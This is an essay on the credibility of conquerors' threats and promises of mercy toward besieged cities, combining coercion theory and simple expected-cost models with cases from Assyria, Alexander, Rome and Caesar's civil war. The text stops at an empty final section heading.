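# Conquerors' reputations for sparing those who submit and destroying those who resist

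## The two-part offer and why each half is hard to believe

Before assaulting a walled city, an invading commander commonly sent a summons, a formal demand for surrender. The people inside could open the gates, pay what he asked and hope he left them alone, or shut the gates and hope the walls held. Many conquerors tried to make the choice easy by attaching a two-part offer to the summons, promising to spare those who submitted and threatening to destroy those who resisted. Versions of this offer appear in the ancient Near East, in the wars of Caesar and the Mongols, and in campaigns of the 2020s.

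The Greek historian Herodotus recorded an early example. Persian commanders wanted some of the Greek cities of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey, to desert their allies without a fight. They told their envoys to promise that the Persians would burn no houses or temples and would treat the cities no more harshly than before. If the cities refused, the envoys were to warn that defeat would bring slavery for the people, castration for the boys, deportation for the girls and the loss of the land. The economist Thomas Schelling quotes these instructions in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) when distinguishing coercion from brute force. Brute force takes a thing whatever its owner wants, while coercion gets the owner to hand it over. Coercion works only if the owner expects pain and can avoid it by complying, so a city that expects to die either way has no reason to open its gates.

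Here, "target" means any city, garrison, faction or institution that has to choose between submitting and resisting. A threat or promise is credible if the target expects the conqueror to carry it out. Commitment is anything that makes it damaging or impossible for him to depart later from the course he announced. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling discusses the classic case of an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy no longer has to guess whether the army would prefer to retreat.

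A conqueror's reputation is what later targets expect him to do, based on what they know he has done. A demonstration is an act of mercy or destruction that he carries out at least partly so that later targets hear of it. The Greek soldier Xenophon described one in his memoir of a long campaign. His commander burned some villages to the ground, then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the people there that he would burn their villages and crops too unless they came down and submitted.

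### Why the threat is doubtful

A conqueror who destroys a city loses trained soldiers in the assault, time the army could have spent elsewhere, and the taxes the dead would have paid. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly debated what to do with Mytilene, a city that had revolted against Athens and then surrendered. Thucydides gives the two main speeches in *The Mitylenian Debate*. Cleon wanted to kill every adult man as a warning to the other allies, and Diodotus wanted to punish only the leaders. Yet even Cleon, like Diodotus, told the assembly that a city retaken after a siege would be a ruined town that yielded no revenue.

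Diodotus also argued that, as things stood, a rebel city that saw it could not win would come to terms while it still had money to pay. If early and late surrender brought the same punishment, he said, every rebel city would hold out to the end. His motion passed narrowly, but the Athenians still executed more than a thousand men they held responsible for the revolt.

The lost taxes matter more to a conqueror who means to stay. Smith and Gray (2025), who studied the conquest of cities across Eurasia, connect plunder with the attackers' mobility. Steppe horsemen and seaborne raiders had less use for a city's future revenue than a ruler who planned to govern it.

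A city's leaders can work out that once the walls have fallen, the conqueror has what he came for, and a massacre will not bring back the men he lost. It can, however, frighten the next city. The threat of massacre is therefore easier to believe when many targets remain, the case that game theorists later modelled, than when the city is the last one.

Some massacres, however, are not calculated. Soldiers who have suffered through a long siege may sack the city in a rage that their officers cannot stop. Schelling counts the slaughter at Jerusalem in 1099 and the fall of Tyre to Alexander the Great among these. Outside Harfleur, Shakespeare's Henry V urges the town to yield while he still has command of his men, because he will not be able to restrain them later. This is a strong threat because the townspeople do not have to believe that Henry would order the killing. But his lack of control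 is also a reason to doubt any promise he makes about how his soldiers will behave once they are inside.

### Why the promise is doubtful

The people of the city have to give up their walls before they find out whether the conqueror will keep his promise to spare them. If he breaks it, they no longer have any means of punishing him.

Schelling explained why this kind of promise is harder to believe than the one in an ordinary deterrent threat. A guard who says "One more step and I shoot" also promises to hold his fire if the intruder stops, and he proves it by not shooting while the intruder stands still. A man who demands that others give ground has to promise that he will not come back and demand more. Schelling thought he could hardly prove that in advance, except by a long record of keeping such promises. Hostages are of limited help because the side that submits usually gives them to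 the conqueror. Caesar kept several hundred from the Gallic tribes he trusted least, which gave those tribes a reason to keep their word but gave him no new reason to keep his.

A conqueror may still break his promise to spare a city that surrenders, even though destroying it also costs him revenue. Many theorists of coercion have assumed that he would not bother, but Pauly (2025) rejects that assumption in *The Art of Coercion*. He adds a step to the usual diagram of a threat: after the target concedes, the coercer chooses again whether to punish. The coercer may have meant to attack all along and made the offer as cover. He may want to make an example of the target, as Henry Kissinger did in 1975 when he urged air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of a captured American ship. He may also learn something from the concession that changes his mind, such as the size of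 a city's treasury.

A commander who promises mercy may also be unable to make his men keep that promise. Pauly cites the surrender of Fort William Henry in 1757, during the Seven Years' War. The French general Montcalm agreed terms with the British garrison, but France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and the terms barred them from taking it. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. Friendly civilians were no safer when an army stormed their town. Wellington's troops sacked three French-held towns in Spain in 1812 and 1813, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities*, and at two of them they murdered and raped the Spaniards they had come to liberate.

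Steps that make the conqueror's threat more believable tend to make his promise less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A larger army is more likely to take the city, but it also leaves the conqueror with less to fear if he breaks his promise.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested part of this on 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025, where China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or had pressed for more. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable. A record of keeping the bargain made the assurance more believable, and respondents were more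 willing to give way when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

Americans answering an online survey are in a very different position from a town council with an army outside, and the betrayal they had to fear was another demand for territory, which is milder than a massacre. Still, the effects are in the direction the theory predicts, and the result on restraint suggests a way around the dilemma. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats. That seems right at least for the two-part offer, because a conqueror who keeps his word to a city that submitted gives the next city no reason to think he would be gentle if it fought.

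### One city's decision

Some invented numbers show how the two beliefs combine. Suppose that tribute costs the city 20 and destruction costs it 100. Its leaders have to estimate three chances:

- *q* is the chance that the conqueror keeps his promise if the city submits. If he breaks it, he destroys the city.
- *s* is the chance that the city falls if it resists.
- *r* is the chance that he destroys a resisting city once it has fallen. If he does not, the city pays the tribute.

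Submitting costs 20 with probability *q* and 100 with probability 1 − *q*, which averages 100 − 80*q*. Resisting costs nothing if the walls hold. If they fall, the average cost is 100*r* + 20(1 − *r*), or 20 + 80*r*, so the average cost of resisting is *s*(20 + 80*r*). The city does better to submit when

100 − 80*q* < *s*(20 + 80*r*), which is the same as *q* > 1.25 − *s*(0.25 + *r*).

If a conqueror destroys every city that resists him, *r* = 1. A city with an even chance of holding out (*s* = 0.5) loses 50 on average by resisting, so it should submit only if *q* is above 0.625. If the army is strong enough to take the city nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), the average loss from resisting rises to 90 and the required *q* drops to 0.125. With enough military power and fear, the conqueror needs much less trust, but he still needs some. At *q* = 0.1, the city would lose 92 on average by submitting,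 so it fights on, although it will probably fall and knows it will then be destroyed. The requirement disappears only when defeat is certain, because any chance of mercy is then worth taking.

A less consistent conqueror needs more trust from the city:

| Chance the city falls (*s*) | Chance he destroys a fallen resister (*r*) | Average cost of resisting | City submits if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
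| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 54 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 18 | never |

A city that submits bears the whole risk of a broken promise, whereas the threat matters only if the city resists and then falls, so the formula multiplies *r* by *s* and leaves *q* alone. A loss of trust in the promise can therefore outweigh a larger gain in the threat's credibility. Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and the conqueror massacres a town to look more frightening. If the news raises *r* by 0.1 but lowers *q* by more than 0.05, because people now doubt that he spares anyone, resistance becomes more attractive to the next city. This effect, in which brutality makes later targets resist more, is called backfire.

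The calculation treats the city as a single person carefully weighing averages. Real cities had factions, and a garrison commander might expect to be treated differently from the merchants he was defending. Each group would then have its own *q* and *r*, and whether the city surrendered might depend on which group controlled the gates.

### Reputation and plain military superiority

Here *s* measures the conqueror's strength, while *q* and *r* make up his reputation. The last row of the table shows the effect of strength alone. If he never destroys a fallen city, a city that resists can lose no more than the tribute, so it is no worse off for resisting.

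But the calculation leaves out the siege. Even a city that holds out suffers hunger, disease and deaths on the walls. If these losses are *c* and the city trusts the promise completely, it now submits to this mild conqueror whenever 20 is less than *c* + 20*s*. With *s* at 0.9, any *c* above 2 is enough. Such a city surrenders because it expects to lose and wants to avoid the losses of a siege, not because it fears a massacre.

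That surrender looks the same to an observer as one produced by terror. A conqueror who keeps winning gains strength and reputation together, so it is hard to say which led the next city to surrender. A bloodless surrender does not settle the question either. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet Schelling attributes its submission to violence, which in his view the Germans had threatened so successfully that they did not need to use it.

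Modern figures count against the idea that strength is enough to make a threat work. In the studies that Pauly collects, the stronger side in a dispute got what it demanded only 36 per cent of the time, and American threats worked in 18 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the study. These were threats between modern states, often over weapons programmes or territory, and an army outside a city's walls is a more immediate threat. The figures may also leave out targets that gave in before anyone threatened them.

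For each conqueror, we need to answer three questions from the historical record. Did he spare the cities that submitted and destroy those that resisted? Did later targets hear what he had done before they had to choose? And did that news lead them to submit when they would otherwise have fought? The third question is much the hardest to answer. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of two cities of similar strength facing the same army, only one of which had heard what happened to its neighbours.

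## Surrender rules from Assyria to the Roman Republic

News of a conqueror's conduct could help him only if it reached the next city before he did. The kings of Assyria, an empire based in what is now northern Iraq, worked hard to spread such news. In the ninth century BC, Ashurnasirpal II had masons carve accounts of his campaigns at his capital, Kalhu. He described flaying rebel leaders, burning captives and cutting off hands and noses. He also listed rulers who had brought him tribute and whose cities he had spared.

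Assyrian kings wrote their inscriptions partly for their gods and for later kings, and few people could read them. Pictures and palace guests probably spread the kings' reputation further. Ashurnasirpal boasted of feeding about 70,000 people when he opened his palace, 5,000 of them envoys from other states. Nearly two centuries later, King Sennacherib lined a room of his palace at Nineveh with reliefs of his siege of Lachish, a town in Judah. The reliefs showed soldiers impaling men outside the walls and families walking into exile with their belongings on carts.

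### The offer as a speech and as a law

In the Hebrew Bible, 2 Kings 18 gives a version of the offer that the people of Jerusalem heard in 701 BC. Sennacherib had already taken most of Judah's fortified towns, and he sent an envoy to speak to King Hezekiah's officials below the city wall. The officials asked the envoy to speak Aramaic, the language of diplomacy, but he continued in Hebrew so that the men on the wall would understand him. He told them that a siege would reduce them to eating their own dung and drinking their own urine. He promised that if they surrendered, each of them would eat from his own vine and fig tree until the king took them away to a land like their own. He then named other cities whose gods had failed to save them.

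The envoy bypassed the king and appealed directly to the people who would starve in a siege. He was also open about deportation, which may have made the rest of the promise easier to believe. But earlier in the same chapter, Hezekiah pays the Assyrians a large sum in silver and gold to withdraw, and they come to Jerusalem anyway. Scholars disagree about whether the events happened in that order. If they did, the people on the wall had good reason to doubt the new promise. Jerusalem did not surrender. In his own account, Sennacherib takes 46 towns and heavy tribute and pens Hezekiah up like a bird in a cage, but he does not claim to have captured the city.

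In Deuteronomy 20:10–15, Moses gives the Israelites a standing law that they must offer peace to a city before attacking it. If the city opens its gates, its people become forced labourers. If it fights, the army must kill all the men and may keep the women, children, livestock and goods. A commander who obeyed this law would not choose how to respond, so a city that knew the law could predict the result of surrender or resistance. How often any army followed the law is unknown.

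The next verses restrict the offer to distant cities. In the land where the Israelites were to settle, they had to kill everyone, so a city there had nothing to gain by surrendering. In the book of Joshua, the people of Gibeon, a nearby town, avoid this fate by putting on worn-out clothes, pretending to have come from far away and obtaining a treaty. The Israelites discover the trick but keep their oath, and make the Gibeonites cut wood and carry water. Many historians doubt that these wars happened as the Bible describes them.

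### Thebes, Tyre and Gaza

Alexander the Great frightened the Greek cities mainly through his treatment of Thebes, which revolted against Macedonian control in 335 BC while he was fighting further north. According to Arrian's *The Anabasis of Alexander*, the rebel leaders told the Thebans that he was dead. When people reported that Alexander was marching on the city, the leaders insisted that it was a different Alexander. He camped nearby and gave the Thebans time to change their minds. According to Plutarch's *Life of Alexander*, he asked the Thebans to hand over only two of the leaders and promised an amnesty to anyone who came over to him. The Thebans replied by demanding two of his generals and inviting all Greeks who wanted freedom to join them.

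The Macedonians and their allies stormed Thebes and razed it. Plutarch says more than 6,000 people died and 30,000 were sold into slavery. Alexander spared priests, friends of the Macedonians, the family of the poet Pindar and citizens who had opposed the vote for war. The last exemption gave people in other cities a reason to argue for submission even if they expected to lose the vote.

Plutarch thought that Alexander destroyed Thebes mainly to frighten the other Greeks into submission, and also to please allies with grievances against the city. Arrian wrote that the allies themselves decided to destroy it. Arrian's Victorian translator, E. J. Chinnock, suspected that Arrian's source Ptolemy, who had been one of Alexander's officers, wanted to clear Alexander of blame. The two accounts are compatible, since Alexander could have left the decision to allies who he knew would choose what he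 wanted.

Other cities gave way quickly. Arrian records that the Arcadians condemned to death the men who had persuaded them to send help to Thebes, and that the Aetolians sent envoys to ask for pardon. Athens broke off a religious festival, out of grief according to Plutarch and out of panic according to Arrian. Alexander demanded that Athens hand over several hostile politicians, then dropped nearly all of the demand when the city pleaded with him. Plutarch could not decide whether Alexander's anger had passed or he wanted to set a merciful act beside a savage one.

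The timing fits the motive Plutarch gives. But the other Greeks had just seen Alexander's army take one of the strongest cities in Greece, so they learned of his strength and his ruthlessness on the same day. The fear did not last everywhere. Sparta, which never joined him, led a revolt against Macedonian rule four years later.

Tyre and Gaza, on the eastern coast of the Mediterranean, resisted Alexander in 332 BC even though he had destroyed Thebes three years earlier. The Tyrians offered to obey him but refused to let Macedonians into their city, which stood on an island about half a mile offshore. He spent seven months building a causeway and gathering ships. Arrian reports that about 8,000 Tyrians were killed and 30,000 people were sold into slavery. At Gaza the commander, Batis, had hired Arab soldiers and stored food for a long siege. The city held out for about two months, its men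 died fighting, and Alexander enslaved the women and children.

The invented numbers for one city's decision, a loss of 20 from submission and 100 from destruction, help to explain why Tyre resisted. With those numbers, a city that fully believes both the conqueror's promise and his threat still does better to resist if it thinks its chance of falling is below one in five, leaving aside losses from the siege itself. The destruction of Thebes showed the Tyrians what Alexander did to a captured city, but not that he could capture an island. Gaza's resistance is harder to explain, because Tyre had only just fallen. Perhaps Batis, who served the Persian king, expected less from surrender than the townspeople did.

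### Surrender into Roman good faith

The Romans had a formal surrender procedure, *deditio*, that gave the defeated no terms. The Greek historian Polybius, in *The Third Punic War*, explains that people who surrendered this way handed over themselves and their land, cities, rivers, harbours, temples and tombs, and were left owning nothing. They placed themselves in Roman *fides*, or good faith. The Roman commander replied that he accepted them, and the Romans then decided what to give back.

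A city considering surrender had to guess how it would be treated from what had happened to earlier cities. Moreno Leoni, in *The Failure of the Aetolian Deditio as a Didactic Cultural Clash*, notes that people who surrendered often expected mild treatment and often got it, and that Roman commanders encouraged this expectation. Commanders also distinguished between those who submitted and those who refused. After defeating the king of Macedon in 197 BC, the Roman general Flamininus refused to give his Aetolian allies the Thessalian cities that had surrendered voluntarily. He let them claim only Phthiotic Thebes (a different city from the one Alexander destroyed), because it had rejected his invitation to surrender.

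The Aetolians later changed sides, lost, and offered their own *deditio* in 191 BC. Polybius says the word "faith" misled them into expecting fuller mercy. The consul Glabrio began giving orders at once, and when their envoys objected, he threatened them with chains. The Aetolians rejected the surrender and went on fighting. The historian Erich Gruen argues that Greeks understood the Roman idea perfectly well and that Glabrio's temper and ambition caused the breakdown. Moreno Leoni defends Polybius, arguing that most Greeks of the time knew little about Roman practices. Either way, the envoys had no agreement they could hold Glabrio to.

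Appian's *The Punic Wars*, written in the second century AD, includes speeches from a Senate debate about peace with Carthage after the war against Hannibal. One speaker wants the Carthaginians to surrender unconditionally, so that they will take whatever Rome grants as a favour and have no treaty clauses to argue over. His opponent lists the Italian peoples whom Rome had defeated and spared, and calls sparing them both generous and useful to Rome. Ancient historians usually composed such speeches themselves, so these may reflect Appian's view of the policy more than the actual debate.

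By Roman custom, a general became the patron of the people who surrendered to him, as the Roman statesman Cicero explains in *On Duties* (44 BC), his guide to moral conduct. A patron was supposed to protect his clients, so a general who mistreated them risked other Romans' disapproval.

The people of a city that the Romans took by storm could expect much harsher treatment than those who surrendered. In Polybius's account of the capture of New Carthage, in Spain, in 209 BC, Scipio waited until enough soldiers were inside, then ordered most of them to kill everyone they met and not to plunder until he gave a signal. Polybius calls this the Roman custom and thinks its purpose was to inspire terror. He writes that in towns the Romans had taken, one could see dogs cut in half among the human corpses.

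The killing stopped when the Carthaginian commander surrendered the citadel and Scipio gave the signal. Scipio then sent the surviving citizens home and promised the craftsmen their freedom if they worked well until Rome won the war. He also offered to return more than 300 hostages the Carthaginians had taken from Spanish families if their relatives would side with Rome. Several Spanish chiefs soon joined him. They may have been afraid of him, but he was also holding their wives and children and treating them well. The episode does show that Scipio could make his soldiers start and stop killing when he chose, so he could keep a promise of mercy.

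### The battering-ram deadline

A commander who offered to spare a besieged city needed to set a point after which it was too late to surrender. Caesar set one in 57 BC, when he besieged the Aduatuci, a people living in what is now Belgium. They had laughed at the siege tower his men were building at a distance, but asked for peace when they saw it move towards the wall. In Caesar's *Gallic War*, their envoys say they have heard from others of his clemency and beg to keep their weapons because their neighbours hate them. Caesar answered that he would spare them if they surrendered before the battering ram touched the wall. They had to give up their arms, but he would order their neighbours to leave them alone.

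The moment a ram touched the wall was a useful deadline because both sides could see it and neither could easily dispute it. It also came before the assault, when surrender could still save many of the attackers' lives. European armies later based siege rules on similar moments.

The Aduatuci threw down a heap of weapons nearly as high as the wall, but they kept about a third and attacked the Romans that night. Caesar's men beat them back, and he sold everyone in the town. The dealers counted 53,000 people. Dopico Caínzos (2023), in *Utiles esse amicos*, lists the sale among Caesar's exemplary punishments. Caesar is the only witness to the treachery, and he profited from the sale. Still, by his account, the Aduatuci had asked for terms because a siege machine made defeat look likely and they had heard that he spared people.

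Dopico Caínzos argues that mild treatment was a practical policy because it let Rome control conquered peoples more easily and stably than force did. Caesar did not apply it to everyone who surrendered. When the Veneti of Brittany surrendered in 56 BC, he executed their whole senate and sold the rest of the people into slavery to punish them for their treatment of Roman envoys. He became better known for clemency later, when he fought other Romans in a civil war.

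Cicero thought the ram was too early a cut-off for surrender. He wrote that Rome should protect people who lay down their arms and throw themselves on a general's mercy, even after the ram has hammered at their walls. This would let a general end a siege without a final assault. It would also make holding out less dangerous, because a city could wait to see whether its walls withstood the ram and then surrender on the same terms. Diodotus had warned the Athenians of a similar effect in the debate over Mytilene.

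### Carthage, 149 BC

In 149 BC the Carthaginians tried to submit before any fighting began, but Rome kept adding demands. The nearby city of Utica had just gone over to Rome. Carthage's envoys, who had full powers, surrendered unconditionally after finding that Rome had already declared war. Polybius writes that the Senate promised the Carthaginians their freedom, laws, territory and property if they sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed whatever the consuls commanded.

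People in Carthage were alarmed that the Roman Senate's reply did not mention the city itself. Mago Brettius told them that the time to ask about it had been before they surrendered. According to Appian, the Senate had also sent the consuls secret instructions. The Carthaginians sent the hostages to Sicily early. Polybius was on his way to join the Romans when he heard that Carthage had handed over the hostages, so he assumed the war was over and sailed home.

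The consuls crossed to Africa and demanded every weapon in Carthage. The Carthaginians delivered 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The consul Censorinus waited until then to tell them that Rome was going to raze the city and that they had to settle at least fifteen kilometres from the sea. In Appian's account, their spokesman, Banno, replied that nobody had ever destroyed a city that had surrendered before the fight and given up its arms and children, and he warned the Romans that they would stain their good name. Appian reports that Censorinus answered that Rome was keeping its promise, because it regarded the people as Carthage, not the ground and buildings.

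Cicero condemned such literal readings of promises, insisting that a promise binds by its meaning and not merely by its words. He gives the example of a general who agreed to a thirty-day truce and then raided the enemy's fields at night. He does not apply this criticism to Carthage, however, and mentions its razing without regret.

Back in the city, a crowd tore apart the senators who had advised giving up the hostages and killed others who had favoured giving up the arms. Carthage declared war the same day. Appian describes men and women working in shifts in the temples to make 100 shields and 300 swords a day, and women cutting off their hair for catapult strings. The consuls were slow to attack, partly because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked. The war lasted three years.

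The Romans hid their final demand and so obtained an arsenal that the Carthaginians would otherwise have used against them. But they also made submission almost as bad as defeat. If submission means a loss of 90 instead of 20, and destruction still means a loss of 100, a city should fight unless its chance of falling is above nine in ten. The Romans had also discredited the Carthaginians who argued for compliance, and the crowd killed many of them. After that, anyone who urged surrender had to explain why this demand would be the last.

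During the siege of Carthage, the Carthaginian commander, Hasdrubal, mutilated Roman prisoners on the walls in view of both sides. He wanted his own people to believe that Rome would never pardon them, so that they would fight harder. Appian says that they instead lost heart and hated him for it. In 146 BC, after six days of street fighting, the Roman commander Scipio Aemilianus promised to spare everyone who left the citadel, except deserters from the Roman army. About 50,000 people came out, by Appian's count. They had good reason to distrust a Roman promise, but by then they were certain to lose. The deserters, about 900 of them, held out in a temple and died there.

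Polybius recorded Greek opinions of Rome's destruction of Carthage. Some called it wise policy to destroy a permanent rival. Others said Rome had once stopped fighting when its enemies submitted but now destroyed them anyway, or complained of trickery unworthy of Romans. Rome's defenders replied that Carthage had surrendered unconditionally (*deditio*), so Rome had broken no promise by giving whatever orders it liked. People in other cities could have accepted that defence and still concluded that *deditio* was dangerous.

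However, communities continued to surrender to Rome. A bronze tablet from Alcántara in Spain records a *deditio* of 104 BC, more than forty years after Carthage fell. The Roman commander returned the people's land, buildings and laws for as long as the people and Senate of Rome wished.

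## Caesar's clemency in the civil war, 49 to 44 BC

In January 49 BC Julius Caesar led troops out of his province in northern Italy and marched south against the Roman government. The Senate had ordered him to disband his army by a fixed date, and it relied on his former ally Pompey to stop him. Romans had to guess how a victorious general would treat other Romans, and they had recent examples. Sulla, who won a civil war in 82 BC, had posted lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward and had confiscated their property, a procedure called proscription. Five years earlier his opponents Marius and Cinna had captured Rome and killed leading senators.

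Caesar was related to Marius and had married Cinna's daughter, while Pompey had fought for Sulla, so people had reason to expect revenge. *César et la clémence* (Ducos, 2005) collects Cicero's fears from the weeks around the outbreak of war. Cicero expected Caesar to be no milder than Cinna in killing prominent men and no more restrained than Sulla in taking rich men's money. He also compared Caesar to Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant who was said to have roasted his enemies inside a bronze bull. In early February he wrote that a massacre would be the worst way for Caesar to secure a lasting victory, but that he knew what sort of men would be advising Caesar.

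In *The Civil Wars*, Caesar describes a consul who had just opened the treasury in Rome when he heard a false rumour that Caesar's cavalry were at the gates, and fled at once. Pompey frightened people too. Before leaving Rome, he told the Senate that he would treat anyone who stayed behind like the men in Caesar's camp. Cicero, who favoured Pompey's side, thought Pompey had long wanted "a sort of Sulla's reign" for himself.

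### Corfinium, February 49 BC

Lucius Domitius Ahenobarbus, whom the Senate had appointed to take over Caesar's command in Gaul, held the town of Corfinium in the mountains east of Rome. He had more than thirty cohorts, units of a few hundred men each, in and around the town. Pompey wrote to him repeatedly, asking him to bring these troops south before Caesar could cut them off. Domitius stayed, and Caesar camped beside the walls with two legions.

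Domitius sent messengers to Pompey to beg for help and promised his own soldiers land from his estates. Over the next few days Caesar received another legion, 22 newly raised cohorts and about 300 horsemen. He had almost finished surrounding the town with a rampart and towers when the messengers returned with Pompey's refusal. Pompey did not trust his legions enough to march them towards Caesar.

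Domitius told his officers that help was on its way, but secretly planned to escape with a few friends. His soldiers noticed how nervous he was and discovered his plan. They seized him and sent word to Caesar that they would open the gates and hand Domitius over alive.

Caesar wanted the town immediately, because a bribe or a false message might change the soldiers' minds. But night was falling, and he was afraid that his own men would plunder the town if they entered in the dark. He accepted the risk of waiting, told the envoys to go back and guard the gates until morning, and posted an unbroken ring of sentries around the walls.

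Shortly before dawn Lentulus Spinther, a former consul, came out and pleaded for his life, reminding Caesar of the favours Caesar had done him. Caesar interrupted to say that he had not left his province to harm anyone. Lentulus asked to go back and tell the others, because some of them were frightened enough to attempt suicide. According to Plutarch, Domitius had already asked his doctor for poison, but the doctor had given him a sleeping draught.

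In the morning Caesar summoned the senators and their sons, the officers, and the knights, the wealthy class below the senators. He stopped his soldiers from insulting them, complained briefly that they had repaid his past kindness badly, and let them all go. The town's magistrates then brought him money that Domitius had deposited there. Caesar knew it was public money that Pompey had supplied to pay the troops, but he returned it to Domitius. He explains that he did not want to seem more restrained about men's lives than about their money. He left the same day, a week after arriving.

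Caesar's account mentions no ransom, hostages or promise from the prisoners to stay out of the war, and Domitius went straight back to fighting him. But Caesar kept Domitius's soldiers, had them swear an oath to him and sent them to Sicily. He gave up a handful of enemy leaders and gained the equivalent of three legions, so he lost much less by this act of mercy than it seemed.

### The letter to Oppius and Balbus

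A week or two later Caesar explained his policy in a letter to Oppius and Balbus, his agents in Rome. *Caesar's 'Programme'* (Canfora 2013) gives most of the text. Caesar is pleased that they approve of what he did at Corfinium and says he had already decided to act with moderation and seek a reconciliation with Pompey. He wants to see whether moderation can win everyone over and give him a lasting victory. He writes that others who used cruelty could not escape hatred or hold on to their victory for long, except for Sulla, whom he does not intend to imitate. He calls kindness and generosity "a new way of conquering" and asks them to think about how to put it into practice.

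Caesar's argument is mainly about keeping power after winning it. A city's surrender is of little use to a conqueror if its people rebel when he leaves. Caesar admits an awkward exception, Sulla, but does not explain it. Sulla had killed his enemies, given up his dictatorship and died of natural causes.

Caesar ended the letter by reporting that he had captured Pompey's chief engineer, Numerius Magius, and released him at once, as he had done with another of Pompey's engineers. If the two men were grateful, he wrote, they should urge Pompey to choose Caesar's friendship over that of people who had always been enemies of both leaders. Caesar was using freed prisoners to carry news of his mercy to the people he wanted to persuade.

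Oppius and Balbus also passed Caesar's letter around. It survives because a copy reached Cicero, who sent it on to his friend Atticus. Cicero called it a sane letter amid so much madness. Barceló (2010), in *Escritos políticos al servicio del poder*, regards it as propaganda that Caesar wrote for circulation. He doubts that Caesar expected it to win over Pompey, since it attacks the memory of Sulla, under whom Pompey had made his name. *Negotiation as a tool for legitimacy in the Roman civil war* (2024) places it in a contest among leaders who claimed legitimacy by contrasting their own clemency with others' cruelty.

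Caesar's letter promising not to act like Sulla was propaganda, but it also committed him to something. Once his agents had spread the promise, any later execution would show the people he was trying to win over that he had lied. The commitment was weak, since nobody could punish him for breaking his word, but it made cruelty more damaging to him.

Caesar does not use the word *clementia*, which means sparing a defeated enemy whom one has the power to kill. Ducos points out that he preferred words for mildness and pity, while Cicero and his friends spoke of clemency. She suggests that Caesar wanted his conduct to seem part of his character rather than calculated. Clemency was an old Roman ideal, and *Mos uetustissimus* (Della Calce 2023) traces it in the historian Livy's stories of generals such as Scipio and Flamininus. Those generals spared foreigners, whereas Caesar spared senators who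 thought of themselves as his equals.

### Who believed him

The Italian towns seem to have believed Caesar quickly. In early March, in a letter that Barceló quotes, Cicero predicted that if Caesar killed nobody and took nothing from anyone, the people who had feared him most would love him most. Cicero wrote that the townspeople and farmers he had been talking to cared only about their fields, little farmhouses and money. They now loved Caesar, whom they used to fear, and feared Pompey, whom they used to trust.

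A few days later Cicero complained that people were delighted with Caesar's "treacherous clemency" and terrified of Pompey's anger. Prominent men were hurrying out to meet Caesar. In February Cicero had written that he feared Caesar's kindness was only a preparation for cruelty like Cinna's. Yet by his own account most people around him were acting as if they trusted Caesar's promise.

It is hard to say how much territory Caesar gained through his clemency at Corfinium, because several towns had already gone over to him. At Iguvium the garrison commander left because he did not trust the inhabitants, and his soldiers deserted on the road. The town council of Auximum told the commander there that it would not shut out a general with Caesar's record. At Sulmo, seven miles from Corfinium, the people opened the gates as soon as they saw Caesar's standards. Caesar had already shown mercy by releasing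 captured officers at Auximum and Sulmo, but he was also popular, close by and better prepared than his opponents.

Plutarch writes that the news from Corfinium cheered people in Rome and that some who had fled turned back. More of Pompey's cohorts deserted as Caesar marched south. When Pompey sailed for Greece in March, Caesar had taken Italy in sixty days with almost no bloodshed. Caesar's speed and Pompey's decision to leave might have been enough without mercy. Mercy probably helped most by giving townspeople and soldiers no reason to fight for a commander who was already retreating.

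Senators were more cautious. Caesar asked them to send a peace delegation to Pompey, but nobody would go. He blamed this on Pompey's threat against those who stayed in Rome. Plutarch also gives that explanation, but adds that the senators may have thought Caesar did not mean what he said.

In April 49 BC Gaius Curio, one of Caesar's commanders, visited Cicero at his villa on his way to govern Sicily for Caesar. Cicero reports that Curio talked freely and said that Caesar had no natural aversion to bloodshed but thought clemency would make him popular, and would turn cruel if he lost the people's affection. Caesar had recently been so angry that he nearly had the tribune Metellus killed for trying to keep him out of the treasury. Curio thought a wider massacre would have followed.

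Evelyn Shuckburgh, who translated the letter, thought Curio's character made him a poor witness and noted that Caesar went on sparing most of his Roman opponents. Curio may also have been showing off his inside knowledge. Even if Curio was right, his remark gave Cicero some reason to expect mercy in the near future. A man who spares people because it makes him popular will keep doing so while he needs popularity. Once he has nobody left to win over, he has less reason to keep his promises. This is the last-target problem, which later models of reputation are meant to solve.

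### Why mercy could push senators towards Pompey

Caesar's mildness also caused him a problem that he did not mention to Oppius and Balbus. A senator who cared only about surviving would be in danger if he stayed in Italy and Pompey won, or if he joined Pompey and Caesar won.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pompey would kill four in ten of the senators who had stayed, and that Caesar would kill only one in ten of the senators he captured. If each side has an even chance of winning, staying carries a 20 per cent risk of death (0.5 × 0.4) and joining Pompey a 5 per cent risk (0.5 × 0.1). Staying becomes safer only if Caesar's chance of victory, *c*, satisfies

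0.4(1 − *c*) < 0.1*c*, which is the same as *c* > 0.8.

A senator who believed both Caesar and Pompey would therefore do better to join Pompey, the harsher of the two, unless he was fairly sure that Caesar would win. This reasoning leaves out the risk of death in battle, the loss of a comfortable life in Italy, and loyalty, which mattered a great deal to Cicero. He joined Pompey in June 49 BC, and Caesar pardoned him after Pompey's defeat. Townspeople faced a different choice because Caesar's army was at their gates and leaving for Greece meant abandoning their farms.

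Caesar responded to Pompey's threat by counting everyone who was not against him as a friend. Cicero recalled this in a speech to Caesar in 46 BC, and said that Pompey's side had counted everyone who was not with them as an enemy. Caesar's policy made neutral men safe from him but did not protect them from Pompey.

### Uxellodunum, Gomphi and Metropolis

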